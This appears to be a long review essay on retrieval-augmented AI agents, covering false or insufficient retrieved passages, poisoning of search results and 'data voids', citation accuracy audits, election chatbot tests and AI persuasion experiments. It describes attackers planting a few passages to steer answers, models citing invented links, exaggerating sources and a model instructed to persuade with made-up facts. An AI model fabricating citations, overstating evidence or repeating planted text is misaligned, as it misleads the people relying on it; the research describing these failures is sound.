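Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models did with text that didn't answer the question. They called a text sufficient if it contained enough information for a plausible answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but insufficient. A passage placing the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient even though it is false, since Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has dismissed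 the story as a myth. The definition deliberately lets false text count as sufficient, because a system answering a live question has no answer key to check the text against.

The researchers labelled 115 pairs of question and text by hand and judged the text insufficient to answer the question in 52 of them. On those 52, the five models they tested answered wrongly 15% (GPT-4o) to 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the time and declined to answer 50% to 73% of the time. With so few questions, one answer changes a model's score by about two percentage points.

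On a larger set of questions, adding text also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Some of that fall is desirable, since a model should answer more often when it has the information it needs. Rashtchian and Juan report a more worrying result for Gemma, a smaller Google model, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The questions for which retrieval found too little may have been harder, so the text may not account for the whole increase.

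All of those models are now old, and missing evidence has become easier to manage. Setiawan gave three small models passages that did not contain the answer. When instructed to decline if the text was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Developers have also built systems that detect missing information and search again, such as the one in Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. Neither remedy helps much when a page gives a wrong answer, because the page still looks sufficient.

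### Passages that contain the wrong answer

Setiawan's main experiment concerned such pages. He took questions with known answers, found a Wikipedia passage that contained each answer, and replaced the answer with a plausible but wrong one. For instance, a passage about the singer of "I'm gonna run away from you" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Each model received the altered passage along with four others that did not contain the answer, so the right response was to decline to answer.

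The models were small by current standards, with between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Even when explicitly told to decline if the text was insufficient, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average. Setiawan also tried four other procedures, and across all five the models gave 2,350 answers. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name or value, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct despite the passage.

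Those percentages leave out the cases where the models declined, which were about 70% of the total. Across all cases, the models repeated the planted answer roughly 18% of the time.

One procedure compared each answer with the model's answer without passages, and withheld it if the two conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%. It also cut the share answered when the passages were good from 79.3% to 33.4%, which would make an agent very unhelpful.

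Setiawan tested no large models, so his percentages should not be applied to them. Large models have more stored knowledge to check a passage against. A live search also tends to return several pages, some of which may contradict the false one, whereas the experiment removed all contradiction. However, Setiawan cites 2024 work by Xie and colleagues in which leading models of the time readily gave answers that contradicted their stored knowledge when the contrary text was coherent and convincing. Stored knowledge cannot help a model check claims about events after its training, and it is unlikely to help much with the opening hours of one clinic. Large models are therefore probably much better than the small ones he tested at rejecting famous falsehoods, but less reliably better at rejecting recent or obscure ones.

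### How outsiders shape the results

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the search version, whereas only people inside the health service can add entries to its closed library. Some of this influence is ordinary marketing. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites a finding by Aggarwal and colleagues that adding statistics and quotations to a text can considerably raise its rank in AI-powered search. This isn't dishonest in itself, and a hospital that adds sound statistics to its vaccine page helps parents. But an agent may also retrieve pages that people wrote specifically for agents to find.

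Propagandists can use the same methods, and they do best where they have little competition. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, describe earlier work by their organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, on how hostile actors influence chatbots by targeting "data voids", subjects on which authoritative information is scarce. A false rumour that the HPV vaccine causes infertility competes with many pages from health agencies, but a rumour about one batch of vaccine at one school may have no competition for several days. Three websites run by the same person could then supply everything the agent finds.

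An attacker may not need much text to change a system's answers. Setiawan cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which adding five specially written passages per question to a system's collection produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time. Getting five pages to the top of a public search engine is harder than inserting them into a test collection. But Walters and colleagues warn that models which answer from snippets may repeat misleading text without opening the page, so an attacker might need to control only a few lines.

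### How retrieved arguments move the model

Search results contain opinions as well as facts, and those opinions can change which side a model takes. Triedman and Shmatikov collected arguments on 107 disputed questions from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They tested nine models, four of them on only the ten most divisive questions. They asked each model to choose a side with no arguments, then with balanced arguments, with three against one, and with arguments for one side only. People wrote all of the arguments, and none was designed to fool a machine.

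Models generally moved towards whichever side had more arguments, but a single dissenting argument could have a large effect. When Meta's Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, it opposed the law every time. With one argument in favour added, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted their answers by more than 50%.

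These are the most striking cases and are not typical. In 39% of the model-issue pairs the researchers examined, the model started out at least 95% on one side, and on some issues even one-sided arguments did not shift its position. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to choose between two positions, which people seldom ask of them in conversation.

An operator tells a persuasive agent which position to defend, but the experiment did not test models given such an instruction. A campaign's agent that reads the opponent's website might concede a point it was supposed to contest. The campaign would dislike this, although the voter might be better informed.

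The effect on refusals is more concerning. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time when its prompt contained no arguments. The refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. If an operator relies on a model's reluctance to take political sides, the first search may remove that reluctance.

### Chatbots in the 2026 US midterms

Several groups used the American midterm elections to test chatbots with live search on questions that had definite answers. The chatbots were general assistants with no candidate to promote, so the results show how live search performs when an operator has not added any incentive to slant the answers. A persuasive agent that urges people to vote would have to answer many of the same questions.

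In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models ordinary voters' questions about ten states, with web search switched on. In English, 29% of the answers had a significant flaw: 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day twice. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 89% of the questions accurately and completely, while Muse Spark did so for 61%. The researchers had picked states where rules were changing or in dispute, so the nationwide error rate may have been lower.

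The same models did much better with well-known falsehoods. When a question contained a false or misleading claim about a topic such as voting machines or noncitizen voters, no model affirmed the claim more than 4% of the time. Results were worse in an earlier test by the monitoring company NewsGuard, which found that leading chatbots returned false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The two tests used different claims, so they do not measure a trend. A plausible reason for the contrast within the 2026 results is that fact-checkers have written a lot about voting machines, while few pages explain one state's new rule on postal ballots.

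Other tests reported different error rates, largely because they counted different things. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's reporting on an October study of seven chatbots, which covered only the practicalities of voting. That study found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

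The Washington Post ran the largest test, described in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026). The newspaper asked six chatbots for guides to the ballot at addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 replies. 48% of the guides did not name the address's congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one, which is about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest such errors, but only because they usually named no district.

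The newspaper traced some of the errors to their sources. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site had placed the county in the wrong district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, called it a "small beta site", said he was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it, and corrected the page. This looks very much like a retrieval-induced hallucination, though nobody can be certain without knowing what ChatGPT would have answered with no search results. The citation was accurate, so a reader who followed it would have found the same wrong district.

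Official records give a single correct district for every address, so an operator could have the agent look up the district there instead of searching the web. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced partnerships with the nonprofit Democracy Works to supply their chatbots with reliable voting information. Schaul and Duncan report that the chatbots still made significant errors.

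## How often cited sources support what the agent says

ChatGPT reported the Georgia website's contents correctly and still gave the wrong district, because the site was wrong. A citation can also fail because the page does not contain what the agent attributes to it. Suppose the search version of the HPV agent tells the father that protection lasts at least ten years, and adds a link. There are four separate questions to ask about that link:

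- Does the page exist? The model may have made up a plausible address.
- Is it on the topic? The link may lead to a page about flu vaccines.
- Does it support the sentence? A page about the HPV vaccine may never mention how long protection lasts.
- Is it a fit source for the subject? The page may contain the ten-year figure but belong to a clinic that sells the vaccine.

A program can answer the first question by requesting the address. A person or a model has to read the page to answer the other three. Researchers use "citation accuracy" for any of the four, which is one reason the error rates they report range from about 2% to more than 60%.

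### Whether the page exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested the web addresses in ten AI systems' answers to 100 research questions. When an address returned an error, they searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for a copy. An archived copy meant that the page had existed and gone offline. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented.

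Eight ordinary models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. Two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invented 10.7%. The second figure mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the average for the ordinary models. The archive misses some real pages, so a few of the addresses counted as invented may once have worked.

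These systems ran on models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Newer models seem to do better, at least with scientific papers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), five of seven research agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cited no invented papers.

Dead links are also easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a small program that tests links, and let them replace the ones that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% in GPT-5.1's answers, and to below 1% for the other two models. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that had already failed, so it is safer for the operator to remove dead links than to rely on the model to do it. This is even simpler with a closed library, because a program can test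 the links for all 60 claims every night.

### Whether the page supports the sentence

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of how often cited sources support what an agent says. The researchers built a dataset called CiteTrace from 11,200 questions posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from medicine and law to bicycle repair. In March and April 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They then downloaded the cited pages they could reach, which left 761,495 citations to judge. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each page with the sentence or two that cited it.

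The judge found that the page supported the sentence in 61.2% of cases. In 24.5% it could not find the main claim on the page, and in 6.1% it found related material about something else. Seo and colleagues add the last two groups together and report that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", though "do not contain the claim" would be more accurate for most of them. The 30.6% leaves out the 7.1% of citations where the agent exaggerated the source and the 1.1% where it reversed the source's meaning. Exaggeration matters a good deal in a persuasive agent, because a change as small as dropping a "may" strengthens the argument. In total, 38.8% of citations did not fully support the sentence.

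Some of these failures are fair inferences from the cited source. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 "did not die", and linked to a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page. The judge labelled the claim fabricated because the page doesn't give that percentage. But the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which implies 99.4% survival.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on questions that required many sources. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Support for the claims was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who skimmed a linked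 page would therefore usually find it on topic, but would have to read it closely to see whether it supported the claim.

Support also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) for two of the models. GPT-5.4's citations supported 79% of its claims with a limit of 2 calls, 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80% with a limit of 2 to 58% with a limit of 150. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. A report based on 150 calls may also contain more detailed claims, which are harder to support. A chat agent that searches once or twice before each reply is closer to the 2-call condition, where about a fifth of the claims lacked support.

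### Whether the source suits the subject

For the fourth question, Seo and colleagues scored six types of publisher from 1 to 5 for each of ten subjects, and had panels of experts check the scores. In medicine, official bodies and research papers get 5, company pages 2, and blogs and forums 1. Across all subjects, 27.1% of citations were to types of publisher that scored 1 or 2. The share was 38.3% in medicine, law and finance, where bad advice does the most damage. The scores depend only on the type of publisher, so an outdated government page scores higher than a careful doctor's blog.

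Models that cited more suitable sources tended to have more citations that failed the support test. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% failed the support test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. When someone asked why they should avoid exercise after giving blood, Haiku relied on a fitness app's blog and matched its wording almost exactly.

That close match raises a doubt about the comparison. For Anthropic's models, the researchers took the text to judge from a field that the company's software supplies with each citation, and this field seems to contain words from the source, not the model's own sentence. If so, the judge was comparing the source with itself, and Anthropic's models look more faithful than they are. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the researchers took the last two sentences before each citation mark, although the model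 may have meant the source to support only one of them. The trade-off persists among the eight models from other companies, but models from the same company behave alike, so these amount to about four independent cases.

Seo and colleagues attribute the differences in suitability mainly to each company's search system, because models of different sizes from one company cite similar kinds of sources. Access to sources probably matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find 102 known articles about a weather pattern. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol found 42 of them on the open web and 82 after the researchers logged in to a university library. An agent running Claude Opus 5 went from 15 to 79. Some journals required a subscription, and one publisher's site blocked the Claude agent even from free articles.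 An HPV agent with no subscriptions may cite a blog's summary of a trial because it cannot open the paper.

### Why other researchers found only 2% to 6%

Walters, Chen and Toni tested models on recently changed facts and reported far fewer bad citations. A citation failed in 2.3% of answers when the model opened and cited a page, and in 6.4% when it read only search snippets.

| Study | Task | Is a claim missing from the page a failure? | Who judged failures | Failure rate |
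|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and colleagues | Give or check one fact | No, the page must contradict the answer | People, where judgement was needed | 2.3% to 6.4% |
| Seo and colleagues | Answer a question from the public | Yes | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Write a research report | Yes | A language model | 23% to 61% for commercial models |

How the studies treat missing claims probably explains most of the gap. In CiteTrace, only 1.1% of citations went to a page that contradicted the sentence, which is below the rates Walters and colleagues found. The two studies roughly agree that contradictions are rare. CiteTrace also counts citations to pages that don't contain the claim, which are much more common.

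The tasks differ as well. A footballer has one current club, and the researchers made sure a page naming it was available. A research report contains hundreds of sentences, many of which combine several sources. Onweller and colleagues also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, though it may have applied only to the last sentence.

The choice of AI judge can greatly change the result. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automatic checkers examined the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarises Reddit discussions. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. The judge in CiteTrace is better validated, since it matched the majority view of three people on about 90% of 200 test cases, but the true rate could still be several points higher or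 lower.

Judges can also fail a good citation because they don't see the whole page. Seo and colleagues kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, or about 8,000 words, so a claim near the end of a long government report would look invented. Onweller and colleagues showed their topic judge only 5,000 characters, although they mention no such limit for the judge of support. Some pages were never judged at all. Seo and colleagues could not download the pages behind 36.8% of citations, often because forums and blogs blocked their program or because the source was a PDF. Leaving out forums and blogs probably makes the share of unsuitable sources look too low, but it could make the share of supported claims look either too high or too low.

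So for the father, the 2% figure is closer to the chance that the linked source contradicts what the agent says, and the 30% figure is closer to the chance that he won't find the claim in it.

### Newer models

The two big audits cover models from 2025 and early 2026, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Walters and colleagues included a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that 2.6% of its answers cited a source that contradicted the claim when it used its own live search.

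Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested Luna and several other recent systems for a different fault, drawing conclusions stronger than the cited sources allow. They extracted the main conclusions from each research report. One AI agent then searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched them for exceptions and contrary findings. A language model judge read both sets of evidence and scored the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5.

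On the largest set of questions, 27.4% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially overstated. The share was 28.9% for Luna, 51.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 59.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93.4% for Gemini Deep Research. Fewer than 2% of each system's conclusions scored 5, the score for claims with no basis in the sources. The newer systems more often left out the conditions under which a conclusion held.

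These percentages are not comparable to the 30.6% from CiteTrace, because they cover a report's main conclusions rather than each cited sentence. They do point to a weakness in ordinary citation checks, which can pass a claim that goes further than its source. If the HPV agent says that the vaccine "prevents cervical cancer" and links to a trial that found fewer precancerous changes in one age group, a checker looking for support will find partial support. Singha Roy and colleagues gave their systems no side to argue for, and an agent with a position to defend has more reason to leave out the conditions on a finding.

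### Where the errors arise in a multi-step agent

A deep research agent often consists of several copies of a model, or several different models, that pass text to each other. Typically, searchers extract passages from web pages, researchers combine the passages into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems of this kind. They compared sentences from each component with the text it had received, looking for claims that the text did not support and citations that had been lost.

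Components that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the excerpts taken from single pages had an error, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in the searcher's summaries of several pages and 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes. The orchestrator's own error rate was 30.9%.

Hirsch and colleagues, however, traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports to the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a sentence that was faithful to its source but no longer cited it. The method probably understates the harm done by the researcher agents' notes, because some notes never reached the report, and when two components damaged the same claim, the error was counted only against the later one.

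The weakest of the three systems, which ran on the small model gpt-oss-20b, failed differently from the other two. Unsupported claims made up 95% of the errors in its reports. It often cited a source for an exact statistic that the source did not contain. This error is particularly bad in a persuasive agent because a precise number with a link looks like strong evidence.

Two simple changes to AI-Q helped somewhat. The first gave the orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that were useful to their sentence rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The second, an instruction not to use information without a citation, had a similar effect on the share of supported claims. With 50 questions and standard errors of about four points, the gain in supported claims could be partly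 chance. The first change is easy to copy, though. In the search version of the HPV agent, the model that writes to parents should receive passages from the page itself, not another model's summary.

### From one citation to a whole conversation

A parent who talks to the agent for a while sees many citations. If each one fails with probability p, and the failures are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n citations fails is

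1 − (1 − p)^n

In a conversation with 12 cited claims, the 2.3% rate for pages that the model opened and cited gives about a 24% chance that at least one link contradicts the agent. The 30.6% rate from CiteTrace, which uses a stricter standard, gives about a 99% chance that at least one link doesn't support the sentence it is cited for.

Citation failures bunch together when a model misunderstands a question or relies on one bad page, so the formula, which assumes they are independent, tends to overestimate the share of replies with at least one failure. In CiteTrace, 13.1% of the citations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the support test, and its replies averaged 12.7 citations. The formula predicts that 83% of replies would include a failure, but only 62.9% did. Part of that difference arises because some replies had many more citations than others.

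A claim may also be true even if the cited source does not support it. Seo and colleagues found that one of xAI's Grok models gave correct details of an image-recognition program but cited a tutorial that did not contain them. When they asked how much vitamin A fish oil contains, all ten models concluded that ordinary supplements contain very little, but the share of citations that failed ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Contradiction by the cited page is much stronger evidence of an error than lack of support. On one set of questions, Walters and colleagues found that the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers but only 6 of 694 current ones.

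An operator who wants every claim to be true should therefore worry most about contradictions. Missing support also matters if the operator wants parents to be able to check the claims, because a father who cannot find the ten-year figure on the page cannot tell whether the agent made it up.

### Whether people open the links

The accuracy of citations matters less if nobody follows the links. Seo and colleagues write that users rarely verify cited pages, but their evidence is thin. They cite a 2003 study of how people judged websites, which predates chatbots with citations by two decades, and a 2023 audit of AI search engines' citations, which didn't examine users' habits. The claim is still plausible, since people use chatbots partly to avoid reading the pages themselves.

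Ding and colleagues (2025) and Miroyan and colleagues (2026) reportedly found that answers with more citations seem more credible to users, whether or not the cited pages support the claims. If this also holds for persuasive agents, an operator could make an agent more convincing by adding links that nobody has checked. The links would then protect parents only if enough parents opened the pages and complained about what they found. A health service could count clicks to learn how many parents open the pages, and it could have a clinician read a random sample of the pages each month.

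## How much facts and retrieval add to persuasion

If the search version of the HPV agent persuades no more parents than the library version, the health service has little reason to accept the extra errors. An agent that searches has more facts to offer, and large experiments show that much of an AI system's persuasive effect comes from the facts it presents. There is far less evidence on whether recent facts persuade better than older ones, or whether finding them by searching makes a difference.

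### More claims, more persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 42,357 British adults took part 76,977 times. They rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that argued for an assigned position, and then rated the opinion again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

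The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, while others told it to use a strategy such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence, worked best, moving people by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic prompt, and so did "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing.

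Prompts that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomly assigned prompts, not claims, and asking for facts can also change a reply's length and tone. Adding one claim to an otherwise identical conversation may therefore not increase persuasion by 0.30 points.

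Another part of the study suggests that claims only partly explain persuasion. The researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade most, and had two open-weight models send the reply it ranked highest. This added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across their experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had tuned for conversation.

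The 0.30 figure still gives a rough idea of how much persuasion might be lost to gaps in a library. Suppose a parent asks the HPV agent 12 questions, the typical number in the Chinese trial, and the agent makes one claim in answer to each question it can handle. A library that covers 90% of questions supplies 10.8 claims on average, and the search version supplies 12. The library version would therefore shift the parent's view by about 0.4 points less on the 100-point scale. The real loss could be larger, because the unanswered question may be the one that worries the parent most, and facts may not change views on vaccines in the same way they change political opinions.

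The search version would have a larger advantage if it also made more claims in each reply. With 25 claims against 11, the same calculation gives it an advantage of about 4 points. But an operator can tell either version to make more or fewer claims, so this advantage need not come from searching.

### What happens to accuracy

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of the claims above 50, a lenient threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

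The share of accurate claims was lower for the models and prompts that persuaded best. Under the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The information prompt also raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, so a listener heard roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most about 8 and 2 under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell under the information prompt, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in a later one.

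Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a persuader with the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal data would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them (30%) inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

A plausible reason for the fall in accuracy is that a model asked for 25 facts runs out of facts it can recall reliably and starts to guess. A model limited to a closed library would run out of entries instead of guessing.

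Excluding falsehoods makes a closed library less persuasive only if the false claims helped persuade people. To test whether they do, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison is weak evidence of how persuasive an agent that lied freely would be.

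Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they trained the open-weight models on transcripts of successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points while persuasion stayed about the same. Replacing false claims with true ones therefore probably makes an agent only slightly less persuasive, if at all. Deleting false claims without replacing them may reduce persuasion more, because the agent has fewer claims to make.

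### Conversation and personalisation

Some of the effect may come from the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 points, and people who chatted with the model moved 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and chatting added 3.6. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

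The researchers point out that smaller studies, including *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had not found this advantage for conversation. The HPV trial is also evidence against it, since government leaflets did at least as well as GPT-4o. Length may explain much of the disagreement. Those leaflets were about three times as long as the 200-word messages, and a nine-minute conversation can hold many more facts than such a message. The British result shows that a conversation persuades more than a short text, but a long page of vetted claims might do as well as a conversation.

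Personalisation added little. The researchers gave some models the listener's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party. This added an average of 0.43 points across methods (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of about 8.5, and no single method added more than one point. An earlier study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also found a modest benefit from matching political messages to readers' ideology. For each standard deviation more liberal readers were, they were willing to give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones.

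This result is compatible with that of the London chatbot on university fees, where matching arguments to the user's concerns made a large difference, because the London baseline picked its counterarguments at random. A language model without personal data can still read what the user types and answer it, so the 0.43 points measure only the added value of knowing about someone in advance. For the HPV agent, finding the right entry for a parent's question probably matters much more than knowing her age or politics.

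### Taking the facts away

*Just the facts* tested more directly what facts contribute by forbidding them in part of an experiment on conspiracy beliefs. The experiment had 1,297 participants and eight versions of a debunking conversation with GPT-4. The conversations still reduced belief when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, asked people to debate it, or had it write concisely. They also reduced belief when the AI offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade.

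The effect disappeared only when the AI was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. With about 160 people per version, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. But the version that only informed people kept the effect, which suggests that a bot built just to answer questions, like the French COVID-19 one, loses little persuasive effect by not arguing.

It makes sense that evidence matters for conspiracy theories, which are claims about what happened, but choosing a candidate also involves values and loyalties. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested how much facts matter to voters before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, models argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in conversations with 1,530 people. The researchers told about half of the models, chosen at random, not to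 use facts. One of these models compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener.

The share of people who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points when the models arguing for him could use facts, and by 2.5 when they could not. Banning facts made no significant difference to how people said they would vote when the models argued for Carney or for either main candidate in Poland. But people can warm to a candidate considerably without changing their vote, so facts may still have made the models more persuasive in those three cases.

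Besides facts, the ban covered "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations", so the models lost most of their means of answering an objection. The Poilievre result therefore shows the combined value of facts and reasoning.

The ban also did not make the models more truthful. In Canada, messages from the models without facts scored 4.7 points lower for accuracy on a 100-point scale, and most of the drop was in the messages for Poilievre. A vague statement that a candidate has a proven record can still be misleading, and it is harder to check than a specific one. An operator who tells an agent to avoid specifics in order to make it safe could make it both less persuasive and less accurate.

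In a similar, earlier experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues found that people changed their minds more in conversations that had more facts and evidence. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the study under its submitted title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, objected that the models had been told to be polite and fact-based. Another referee asked for an experiment that assigned the strategies at random. When the researchers revised the paper, they added the Canadian and Polish experiments, which assigned the use of facts at random.

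### Which of these agents could search

None of the results so far required a search engine. Hackenburg and colleagues describe web search only for the model that checked the claims, so the persuading models apparently argued from memory. Their findings show that facts persuade and that a model can produce many of them without looking anything up.

The persuader in the US election experiment could search the internet. One AI agent decided whether a reply needed a search, a second ran it, and a third wrote the message. The Canadian and Polish experiments used several models. The description of the Canadian experiment calls its procedure similar to the American one and lists no change to the search step, but it is unclear how freely those models could search. The researchers compared the models with each other, not the same model with and without search. Accuracy hardly varied between models.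 In Canada, DeepSeek's messages scored about 2 points lower than GPT's, and Llama's scored about 1 point higher than GPT's.

Comparing effect sizes across studies is a poor way to judge search, because the studies also differed in topic. The American system moved people's preferences between the candidates by about 3 points out of 100. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) gives 3.9 points for likely Trump voters who talked to the version supporting Kamala Harris. Both figures are well below the 9.4-point average in the British experiments, where the models had no search. But most Americans had firm opinions of Donald Trump long before the experiment. When Lin and colleagues tested a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

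Their supplement includes a rough test of how search affects accuracy. The researchers had 12 other models write a first reply to each of 400 participants' opening messages, apparently without search. A fact-checking model from the company Perplexity gave GPT-4o's replies an average score of 54 out of 100, and the best of the 12 models scored 62. The system used in the experiment, which combined GPT-4o with Perplexity's search, had scored 66 on its first replies. This suggests that search made GPT-4o's replies about 12 points more accurate.

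The true gain may be smaller, because the same company supplied both the search and the checker, and the checker may have consulted the same pages as the persuader. Nobody read the 12 models' replies in a conversation, so the test did not measure whether the more accurate replies would have persuaded more people.

Even with search, messages supporting Trump in the experiment scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than messages supporting Harris. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Vargiu and Nai attribute such gaps to "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Since this system could look things up, part of the problem may instead lie in the pages it found or in how it used them. One side may also have had fewer true arguments on the topics that participants raised, so that a model instructed to argue anyway used weaker claims.

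### Facts about an event a few days old

Search should help most with events after a model's training. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* studied such a case in an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after a gunman shot at Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. People who held such views had a five-turn conversation with a language model that tried to change their minds.

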